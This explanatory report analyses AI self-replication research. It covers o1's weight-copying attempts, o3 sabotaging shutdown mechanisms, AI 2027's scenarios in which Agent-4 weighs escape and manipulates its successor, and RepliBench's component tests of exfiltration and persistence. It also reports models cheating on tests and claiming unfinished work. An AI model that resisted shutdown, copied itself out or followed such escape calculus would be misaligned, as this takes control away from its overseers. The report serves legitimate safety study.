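The 2% figure for o1 is conditional. It describes how often the model tried to copy its supposed weights once it was in a situation designed to tempt it. To estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, one also has to know how often such situations arise:

attempts per day = sessions per day × share of sessions with such a situation × rate of attempts in that situation

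Suppose that people run a million sessions a day and that one in 100,000 presents a similar temptation. If models tried to copy themselves in 2% of those cases, there would be an attempt about every five days. If the situation arose in only one session in ten million, there would be one about every 500 days. Nobody has measured how often it arises, which affects the number of attempts as much as the 2% rate does. An attempt in a customer's session would nearly always fail because the model can't access its weights there. Sessions inside the developer are more worrying, because agents there may work close to the weights and may well read about plans to replace them. If a developer's agents met the situation 50 times, with an independent 2% chance of an attempt each time, the probability of at least one attempt would be about 64%.

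Later testing has not found models copying themselves without some such trigger. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Palisade Research similarly wrote in May 2026, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, that specific triggers usually bring out the behaviour and that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate.

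*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), from November, estimates a model's ability to replicate by combining its success rates on sub-tasks such as finding the agent's files, copying them to another machine and starting the copy.

### Whether a copy would serve the model's goals

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that a model with goals of its own would want its weights copied somewhere safe, though most discussion of self-exfiltration takes this for granted. They are two law professors and a philosopher who took up the subject because the law cannot deter an AI without knowing which AI to punish. They define an agent as whatever has a coherent set of goals. That might be the weights, but it might also include the agent's memory, its current conversation or a group of helpers working together. If it includes more than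 the weights, copying the weights alone would leave part of the agent behind.

Even if the weights were enough, the agent's goals might be what philosophers call indexical, meaning that they are achieved only if this particular agent achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. Similarly, a model might want to be the one that helps the user. A copy would then be a separate agent, and its success would do nothing for the original. A model that wanted some change in the world, no matter who brought it about, would have a much better reason to make copies, provided they shared its goal.

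The Fudan experiments show that a copy may not share the original agent's task. In one 2024 test, the researchers wanted a chain of copies, so they told the agent to copy itself and then tell the copy to do the same. Without that message, the copy would have had the original's training but not its task.

There is little evidence about what models care about. Arbel and colleagues rely on experiments in which Palisade Research tested whether models would let people shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the machine held the model's only copy and that it would never run again, the models that already resisted did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models have a self-interested concern for their copies, since losing one copy seems to matter more when there are no others. But the added sentence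 also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, which could have increased resistance even if the models had no view about copies. Other small changes in wording affected the results too. For example, o3 resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down than when told to let "yourself" be shut down.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose safety risks. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can lead a model to accept shutdown only if what it is trying to preserve is in its weights. If a model's goals belong to one conversation or one group of agents, the promise gives it no reason to accept shutdown, though such a model would also have little reason to secretly copy its weights elsewhere.

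## April 2025: what AI 2027 says about Agent-2

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the Fudan team had already shown open-weight models copying themselves to machines they had access to. *AI 2027* imagines a much stronger model, Agent-2, that could also break into the machines and stay hidden there. It describes this ability in a few sentences of a long story about AI taking over AI research, and the rest of the story makes little use of it.

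### The writers and their method

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a scenario that foresaw broad controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier.

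The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. Later they added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, companies and AIs, and took comments from more than 100 people.

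Exercises like these can show that a government would probably react to something the writers had overlooked. But the players have to assume what the model can do, so the exercises can't test whether it will be able to break into a server by a given month.

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The writers were much less confident about 2027 onwards, when AI in the story starts to speed up its own development. During 2027, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at every task, and the writers thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. The Agent-2 passage is set in January 2027, at the start of this less certain period.

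In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for that level of detail. He accepted that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thought specific possibilities were worth working out even when any particular one is unlikely. It would therefore be a mistake to read the passage as predicting this exact finding in this exact month.

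The writers invented the company in the story, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months and concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research, which it numbers from Agent-0 upwards. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that, in the story, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

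### What the safety team finds

In AI 2027, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running AI experiments by January 2027, and it triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. Nobody trained it specifically to replicate, but the training that teaches these models to write code and browse the web also makes them good hackers. By February, Agent-2 is only a little worse at hacking than the best humans. Pan and colleagues found a modest version of this pattern in real models, where those that did better on general tests were also better at copying themselves.

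In AI 2027, the safety team concludes that if Agent-2 had already escaped and wanted to "survive" and "replicate", it "might be able to do so". AI 2027 puts quotation marks around "survive", "replicate" and "want", which lets it describe what the model might do without claiming that the model has desires. In the passage, the copies serve only to give the model a secure base from which to pursue "whatever other goals it might have".

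AI 2027 leaves open how well Agent-2 would do after the first few weeks. The text is consistent with an Agent-2 that sets up a few hidden copies and loses all of them within a month, and also with one that multiplies for years, which is the case that worried METR. The safety team has found that the first copies are possible, but has found nothing about whether Agent-2 would make copies faster than they were removed.

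A real safety team would also have to report how it tested the model. AI 2027 gives no success rate or number of attempts, and it does not say how well the owners had protected the target machines or whether anyone was watching them. A team could write "might be able to" after one success in 20 tries against unprotected machines, or after 19 in 20 against well-protected ones. Leaving out these details is reasonable in a story, but it means that no single real experiment can confirm or refute the passage.

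OpenBrain responds by not releasing Agent-2 to the public. AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing this decision, because the company wants the model for its own research anyway. Only about 250 people, not counting spies, know everything Agent-2 can do. Of the 200 who work at OpenBrain, ten are on the alignment team, which tries to give the models the intended goals. Withholding the model stops customers from misusing it but does little to prevent an escape, since Agent-2 would be escaping from OpenBrain's own machines.

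Escape is less attractive than it sounds because OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously and updates its weights every day. An escaped copy would miss those updates unless it could arrange its own training. By March 2027 OpenBrain has the much stronger Agent-3, so escaped copies would soon be competing with better models that run on far more hardware.

### What becomes of Agent-2

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027. By August, DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, has tested the model, put it to work and trained it further, but it is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace because it lacks compute.

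So Agent-2's weights leave OpenBrain's control because people steal them, and the copies then work for a government in its own data centres. METR wouldn't call these copies rogue, because people still control them. The January passage uses the word "somehow" instead of explaining how the model would get out, but in the writers' best guess at events, the weights get out because a state wants them.

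The safety team also wondered whether Agent-2 would want to replicate. AI 2027 answers this in a later note on the models' goals, which describes Agent-2 as "mostly aligned", meaning that it largely has the goals its developer intended. It flatters people and repeats the company's line, but it isn't plotting anything. Agent-2 would therefore probably not have tried to escape in January, when the team was worried about it.

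Agent-2's successors are progressively less trustworthy. Agent-3 is honest only about things its training could check, but it doesn't work against the company. Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, does work against the company. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and it ends up wanting to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. AI 2027 describes all this as very uncertain and says Agent-4 might well care about people to some extent.

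Arbel, Goldstein and Salib asked whether a model's goals belong to its weights, a single conversation or a whole group of agents. In AI 2027, they belong to the group. An individual copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down, because this happens constantly in ordinary research. The collective does try to preserve itself, much as a company does while its employees come and go, but it would have little reason to smuggle out one copy for that copy's own sake.

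Government officials start to plan for a rogue AI in August 2027, a month before Agent-4 appears, though they think it unlikely. According to *AI 2027*'s notes, defence officials are more afraid of what an escaped AI could do with a hostile country's help than of what it could do alone. The notes compare such an AI to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, allied with rival cities and came back to destroy it. Nobody in the story knows how to prevent such an alliance, but the officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres where they detect anything suspicious.

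### Why Agent-4 doesn't escape

Agent-4 is better than Agent-2 at everything escape would require, and it has a motive. AI 2027 still keeps it in its data centre and asks about escaping, "why would it?" If Agent-4 appears trustworthy, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design the next model, Agent-5. It can then give Agent-5 goals that suit Agent-4.

Staying also gives Agent-4 far more resources than escaping would. Inside OpenBrain, 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed. If 300 copies escaped and somehow ran as fast, they would be a thousandth of that workforce and would also have to hide.

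AI 2027 describes escape as possible but not the most likely course, since somebody would probably notice eventually and the disadvantages would outweigh the benefits. It gives three reasons this judgement might be wrong. Agent-4 might find it hard to control its successor's goals. OpenBrain might be in such a hurry to beat its rivals that it would respond weakly even if it discovered the escape. And escaped copies could act quickly and aggressively without waiting for human approval.

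Neither ending of *AI 2027* includes an AI that escapes by copying itself. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, despite evidence that it is working against them. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gains power through good advice, office politics and lobbying, and by 2028 it has almost complete control of OpenBrain's compute. It considers an open coup too risky while people could still "pull the plug". It makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

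In this ending, companies, ministries and armies willingly install huge numbers of copies of Agent-5, so it has no need to break into their computers. The nearest thing to a rogue deployment is inside OpenBrain, where AI 2027 says Agent-4 could probably gain control of some of the servers it runs on and hide part of its research there. An outside defender looking for stolen compute would not see any of this.

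In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four the other way. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so that they can no longer coordinate easily. Researchers question older versions of the model separately, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. Later the Chinese model DeepCent-2 betrays its own government by secretly offering the American model a deal. The offer is untraceable, and DeepCent-2 could deny it if word got back to China. *AI 2027* doesn't describe DeepCent-2 escaping to make the offer.

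The slowdown ending is less convincing on this point than the race ending. Agent-4 had a good reason to stay while OpenBrain trusted it, but after the vote it has much less to lose by escaping. Suppose it has a 60% chance of achieving its goals by staying and a 20% chance by escaping, so it stays. If its chance by staying then falls to 5% because researchers are about to prove that it lied, escaping becomes the better option, even though neither its abilities nor the company's security has changed. The locked memory and closer monitoring would make escape harder, which may be enough to explain why it doesn't escape, but AI 2027 doesn't describe Agent-4 even trying.

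Steven Veld took up this problem in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published in January 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the original scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped him develop his version. Veld thought it plausible that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight". His Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to find it out and prepares to leave, but it would copy out its own weights only as a "final backstop", because doing so would leave it with little compute, no powerful allies and no excuse if caught.

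Agent-4 prefers to let another Chinese theft succeed, which gives it all three. It sends its weights to machines elsewhere only after DeepCent also decides to freeze it, and later publishes them so that any government can run it. Even in a story designed to explore how Agent-4 would resist a shutdown, it copies itself covertly only after a better option is no longer available.

### Whether enough servers could run it

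In an online discussion of the scenario, one reader objected that a model like Agent-2 would be so expensive to run that only a few servers could hold a copy, and their administrators would surely notice. Another reader replied with a rough calculation from remembered figures. OpenBrain has about 15% of the world's AI compute and could run about a million copies if it used all of it. The share of the world's AI compute that one copy needs is then:

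0.15 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000015

This is 1.5 ten-millionths, which the reply rounded to one. At that rate, all the AI compute in the world could run nearly seven million copies. The scenario's figures for Agent-3 give a similar order of magnitude. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute, so all of its compute could run about 3.3 million. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute by August 2027, so one copy needs about 0.6 ten-millionths of the world total.

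In AI 2027, China has the equivalent of three million H100s in mid-2026, or about 12% of the world's AI compute. That implies about 25 million worldwide. 1.5 ten-millionths of that is just under four H100s, but it takes 38 just to hold Agent-2's weights.

A large data centre loads the weights once and uses them to run many copies at the same time, so the average copy needs only a few chips, but the first copy in a new place needs enough chips to hold the whole model in memory. The calculation in the reply therefore underestimates, by a factor of about ten, the chips a model would need to establish itself somewhere new. Newer chips with more memory would narrow the gap.

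After the correction, 25 million chips would still make about 650,000 sets of 38, so the objection that only a few servers could hold Agent-2 is wrong. However, the number of real opportunities would be much smaller. The chips in a set need fast connections to each other, so they can't be spread across 38 different offices. One data centre may contain thousands of sets, all under a single owner who can search them together. Companies also buy these chips to use them, so an unauthorised model would usually take capacity that someone else expected to have.

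The calculation also doesn't address the second half of the objection. It gives a limit on how many copies the hardware could run, but doesn't cover getting access to the machines or whether the administrators would notice.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

An alternative scenario, the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, follows *AI 2027* until mid-2026 and then focuses on escaped AI copies. The first AI able to replicate without human control appears early that year. About six months later, somebody releases a model with this ability as open weights. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately set it up to replicate on its own, often giving it some money to start with.

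This beginning does not depend on the two conditions in the Agent-2 passage, because the weights are already public and a person can give the order to copy. The writer calls all of these AIs rogue because nobody can control them any more, although many still follow their original instructions and send their earnings to the people who released them. METR uses "rogue" more narrowly.

By November 2026 about 100,000 rogue copies are running. The writer divides them by purpose: 70% try to make money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare for states, 7% have miscellaneous aims, and 3% are destructive. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres, so they go after the most harmful first. (In October 2026, Sourbut still regarded full escape as hypothetical.)

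In AI 2027, after China steals Agent-2 in early 2027, the United States uses the model for cyberwarfare, and its weights leak to people who sell access to them. Agent-2 replaces most of the older rogue agents, and the total number of rogues reaches about a million by spring and 1.7 million by midyear. A tenfold rise in about five months is a doubling roughly every six weeks. Growth then slows, as one would expect when the easiest machines to take over run out and governments start checking who rents compute.

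If, as the server calculation suggests, a million copies of Agent-2 need 15% of the world's AI compute, a million rogue copies would use as much as OpenBrain, and 1.7 million would need about a quarter of the world's supply. It is hard to believe that cloud companies and governments would lose that much. The copies could run more slowly, though. At a tenth of the speed, a million would need 1.5%, which is still an enormous amount of hardware to rent or take but no longer absurd. They would also do only a tenth as much thinking, which matters more than how many copies there are.

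Things then go wrong in a different way from *AI 2027*. Terrorists use Agent-2 to work on a biological weapon, and in August 2027 a pandemic breaks out, which may have come from their programme or from careless research. In October Agent-4 sees that a safer model is about to replace it, so staying is no longer a good option. It escapes from OpenBrain, which *AI 2027* considered unlikely, and starts to build Agent-5.

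The outcome is more hopeful than the original race ending, in which humanity dies, and less dominated by America than the slowdown ending. Because the rogue AIs cause repeated crises, the United States and China cooperate earlier and more sincerely. Together they build an aligned superintelligence and new secure hardware that keeps the rogue AIs from getting compute. Agent-5 faces an opponent with more resources and settles for territory in space, while two politically balanced "half-worlds" share the rest.

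The timeline fills a gap, since *AI 2027* says little about what many people would do with a capable open-weight model. The timeline's hopeful ending depends on the crises being bad enough to force governments to cooperate but not bad enough to prevent it. Governments could plausibly blame each other for the rogue copies instead, particularly since a fifth of the copies began as state weapons.

### How the authors' dates have changed

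In a note added in November 2025, the AI 2027 team explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The title had led many readers to think that the team expected AGI in 2027.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026 or earlier, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

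The team had already revised its views before that note. In July 2025 it moved its median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all of the best engineer's coding faster and more cheaply, a year and a half later. In December it corrected a wrongly drawn curve in one of the scenario's graphs. FutureSearch's *Parts of a 2025 forecast of dangerous AI* (2026) describes how the dates drifted later during 2025 and then moved earlier again in early 2026. FutureSearch's forecasters had worked with the team on the original estimates.

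The later forecasts use two other milestones. An "automated coder" is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Medians from 2028 to 2035 |
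| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All six forecasters: probably during 2027 |

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the critic Gary Marcus took the later dates as proof that people had been planning around a fantasy, but the postponement did not last. He had called the scenario "a work of fiction" from the start. That is a fair description of its form, and it would be foolish to treat any one month in it as established.

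The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the team's forecast dates earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the team expected. According to the project's figures, much of the change came from METR's estimate of how long a task an AI can complete. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the task length he thought AI would have to reach to fully automate coding, from three years of human work to one.

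By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

The larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to a new estimate from METR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR thought that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If this is right, AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario. All six forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The five-month lead could shrink or grow considerably, because Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, and METR's range for the overall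 speed-up is 1.3 to 3.

Kokotajlo's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation rather than a further revision. The podcast summary *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that superintelligence arrives in 2040 in that story because the United States and China agree to delay it.

These dates all concern the automation of coding and research, and the team has not published a matching series for escape. In *AI 2027* the finding about Agent-2 comes two months before the superhuman coder, but a change in one date need not change the other. An agent could break into a computer and install software without being able to replace a company's researchers. The team's shift to later dates for automated research in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that covert replication was further away, and its shift to earlier dates in 2026 is similarly indirect evidence that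 covert replication is near.

### How the hacking prediction fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first year of the story with what happened. It estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. If the 65% rate had applied throughout, the world would reach the story's January 2027 in about December 2027. At the 75% rate, it would do so in about August 2027.

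The estimate is a poor way to date the Agent-2 finding because seven of the 15 predictions behind it concern computing power, and the others discussed concern coding, revenue, company valuations and how much AI helps with AI research. An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, grades each prediction and has a category for those that nobody can test yet.

In its grading of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project came closest to assessing escape when it judged the claim that Agent-1, the model before Agent-2, would be a good hacker by late 2025. It described AI's hacking abilities as very strong when assisting people, but found it "unclear how good AIs are on their own". A skilled person who uses an AI to help break into a computer can choose the approach, notice mistakes and decide when to stop, but Agent-2 would have to do all of that itself.

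## April 2025: how RepliBench tests the separate skills

In the month that *AI 2027* came out, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025), a set of tests for roughly the ability that the story's safety team finds in Agent-2. They split self-replication into separate skills and measured each one, rather than asking any agent to escape.

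### Breaking replication into parts

The team adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. The engineer starts with the failure, asks what would have to happen first, and asks the same about each answer until the events are simple enough to study directly. Black and colleagues started with an AI that replicates across the internet and arrived at four abilities:

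- obtaining resources, meaning the money or compute to run copies
- obtaining weights, which the model has to get out of a controlled environment
- replicating onto compute, by setting up a working copy on a new machine
- persistence, which means keeping access to that machine and staying out of human control for long periods

RepliBench tests these skills with 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, the agent opens an account with a cloud company. In another, it tries to copy a set of weights to a different server, past defences of varying strength. A family called recursive replication resembles the Fudan experiments, since the agent has to put a working copy of itself on another machine and that copy has to be able to do the same.

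RepliBench tests escape from the developer, which the 2023 definition of autonomous replication deliberately left out. That part of the test is irrelevant for an open-weight model. In the Agent-2 passage, the AI would break into other people's servers, whereas the agents in AISI's published RepliBench examples sign up for an account and rent servers.

All the tests ran in sandboxes. Where possible, the researchers replaced outside services, such as payment companies and cloud providers, with simulated versions.

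### What a score of 50% means

The main results use a measure called pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

An agent that fails 93% of single attempts still has a pass@10 of about 52%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares this measure with a much stricter one, pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. For ten independent attempts, that is the single-attempt success rate raised to the tenth power.

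| Success on a single try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | practically zero |
| 20% | 89% | practically zero |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 60% |

An average pass@10 of 50% can correspond to an average single-try success rate anywhere between about 7% and 50%. For example, an agent that always completes half the tasks in a family and never completes the other half averages 50% on both measures.

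In 2026, AI models still could not reliably repeat many of the tasks they could complete once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports tests in which each model attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of completing a task all 20 times averaged 18%. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 48%.

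How much this matters for replication depends on whether the agent can try again after failing. An agent whose application for a cloud account fails can often fill in the form again, so pass@10 is a fair measure there. If a failed attempt to copy the weights alerts the developer's security team, the agent may never get another. An agent with a 7% chance of success on each try at each of four steps would get through all four about once in 14 attempts at the whole sequence if it had ten tries per step, but about once in 42,000 if it had only one.

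A generous measure is useful for showing that a model can't do something, because a model that fails ten times has had a reasonable chance to succeed. But ten failures don't prove inability, since a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time.

### What the models could do

The paper reports results for five frontier models, of which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest variant of each family counted.

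AISI's *RepliBench* blog post gives the same two scores without naming the model, but says the institute tested seven models. Its chart shows only the five that performed best, which may explain the difference. The post also gives the number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86, the paper's figure, in another.

Models did well where a service had a clear interface. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, choose a machine of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency payments. This was progress from 2023, when METR watched one agent rent a server and then get stuck. The RepliBench models could also write programs that spread by themselves, get weights out past simple security and sometimes persuade simulated people to give them money.

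The agents failed completely at "know your customer" checks, in which a bank or other company asks for proof of identity. They had to produce a convincing identity document and a matching photograph, but often produced crude drawings. They also struggled to get past more realistic defences around model weights, and to set up agents that would keep running reliably on new machines.

Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but thought the ability could emerge soon if the models improved in their weak areas or had human help. An accomplice with a passport and a bank account could pass the identity check for the agent, so the models' failure at that task offers little protection against somebody who wants an AI to replicate. It may not protect for long against an AI acting alone either, because AISI expected the better image generators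 released after the tests to raise scores on the task substantially.

The difficulty with lasting deployments is probably the more important weakness. An agent that can't keep its copies running has to replace them repeatedly, which costs money and gives defenders more chances to notice it.

### From the parts to the whole

AISI breaks autonomous replication into separate tasks and reasons that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". A developer could use this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, by showing that the model lacks at least one skill it would need.

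The argument is valid if the missing skill is necessary, but sometimes an agent can work around it. An agent that can't pass a bank's identity check might hold its money in cryptocurrency, which the tested models already handled well. An agent that can't steal closed weights might use open ones. So failing a task is strong evidence that an agent can't replicate only when it has no way around the task. A list of tasks isn't enough to establish that, because the researchers would also have to think of the routes a capable AI might find.

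The other condition is that the model failed because it lacked the skill. In some runs, models claimed to have finished without doing anything. Some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, while others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious or stopped early despite instructions not to. A score that includes such runs reflects willingness as well as capability, and could understate what the same model would do with different instructions or training.

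The opposite inference is much weaker. An agent could pass every task and still fail to replicate, because RepliBench tests the skills separately and a mistake in one task can't affect the next. In a real attempt, the agent would have to carry passwords, file locations and half-finished work between stages, and notice if an earlier step had failed without an obvious error. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that small models could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when joining them.

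The best models of 2026 have less trouble with long sequences. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to carry out a multi-stage attack. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. The networks had no defenders and the agent started with access to them, but the results weaken the argument that agents able to do each step separately will always fail at the full sequence.

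An October 2026 review shows how easily people can misread component tests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to, whether they covered all of it, and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the reviewers scored each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. For autonomous replication they used two studies, and counted the Fudan team's 2025 experiment as weak evidence for the ability and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. Under their rules, this conflict made the overall verdict "speculative".

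The two studies conflict much less than that verdict suggests. The Fudan agents started with valid credentials and an idle machine. RepliBench tested whether a model could also get the money, the weights and the machine, and then keep the copy running. A model can easily succeed at the Fudan task and fail several of RepliBench's. Uuk and colleagues call the studies complementary, since one covers many single tasks and the other covers fewer tasks in more depth. They also observe that neither study shows sustained replication through a realistic chain of obstacles, which is more useful to know than the verdict.

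*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats work of this kind as "evidence about specific component capabilities" and says it doesn't show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It seems right to read a high RepliBench score the same way.

### Simulated services and missing defenders

Simulated tasks tend to be easier than real ones, because a simulated cloud company has only the checks that the researchers built into it. A real company may freeze an account over an odd payment, ask for more documents or change its website halfway through the process.

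The lack of defenders matters most for persistence. In one persistence task, the agent must follow a fixed specification to build a system that coordinates a network of machines, which tests its engineering. Whether the system would last outside the test also depends on how hard the machines' owners look for it. In terms of the simple growth model, RepliBench gives some idea of how readily agents could make copies, but very little idea of how quickly people would remove them.

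Other features of the tests bias the scores downwards. AISI often can't retrain the models it tests, doesn't always build a task-specific harness, and limits how much compute an agent may use. In later work, AISI found that raising the compute limit changes both the measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Models' ability to recognise tests is also a growing problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly behave differently when they recognise one. Cheating, however, can raise scores, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

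A determined user with a good harness might well get more from a model on a single skill, such as renting a server, than AISI did. But the scores probably overstate an agent's chances of completing the whole chain against companies that are watching.

AISI would like more realistic tests, but these can be dangerous. In 2026 it gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation, to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. If so, even good laboratory evidence will not settle whether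 agents could use those abilities in the real world.

### The scores after April 2025

The rise from 5% to 60% in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, comes from RepliBench. These figures aren't directly comparable with the April results because they cover only 11 of the 20 families and give the average success rate over ten repeats, not the chance of succeeding at least once. Two unnamed models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025.

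An average of 60% is much harder to achieve than a pass@10 of 50%, though the 11 families may be easier or harder than the full set. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four steps, and only one try at each, would still complete all four only about 13% of the time.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models were best at getting money and compute, but still struggled with the later stages of setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI judged that models were improving at the necessary skills in controlled settings but were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to.

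The Trends Report defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt, but the RepliBench agents were instructed to do the tasks. The 60% figure therefore measures capability, not how often agents copy themselves spontaneously.

Much of the improvement probably came from agents becoming more capable in general, as the Fudan results also suggested. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, agents' success rate on AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

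As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no second Trends Report and no newer RepliBench scores, so the latest public figures describe models from the summer of 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then. In May 2026 AISI wrote that the length of hacking tasks they could complete alone was doubling every few months, faster than before. Current models would very likely score well above 60% on the same 11 families, but a higher score would not show whether an agent could use the skills together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* began to test that, also in May 2026, by combining hacking and copying in one experiment.

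## 2023 to 2026: self-replication in company safety policies and government rules

While researchers were developing these tests, AI companies were deciding how to respond if a model passed them. Anthropic at first promised stronger safeguards for any model that showed early signs that it could replicate. It withdrew that promise in October 2024, and OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. By spring 2026, neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a replication threshold that automatically required new safeguards.

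### Replication as a trigger

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its policy on promises that, if a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would have certain safeguards in place before training the model further or releasing it. These levels formed the safety scale that Amodei later described to Ezra Klein. A model would reach level 3 if it made deliberate catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, substantially more likely, or if it showed "autonomous replication in the lab", which Anthropic defined as a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks. The team that became METR helped to design the tasks.

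If a model reached level 3, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and other attackers without a state's resources would be unlikely to steal its weights. If that security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could release the model only after experts had spent many hours trying to get help with causing a catastrophe from it and had failed.

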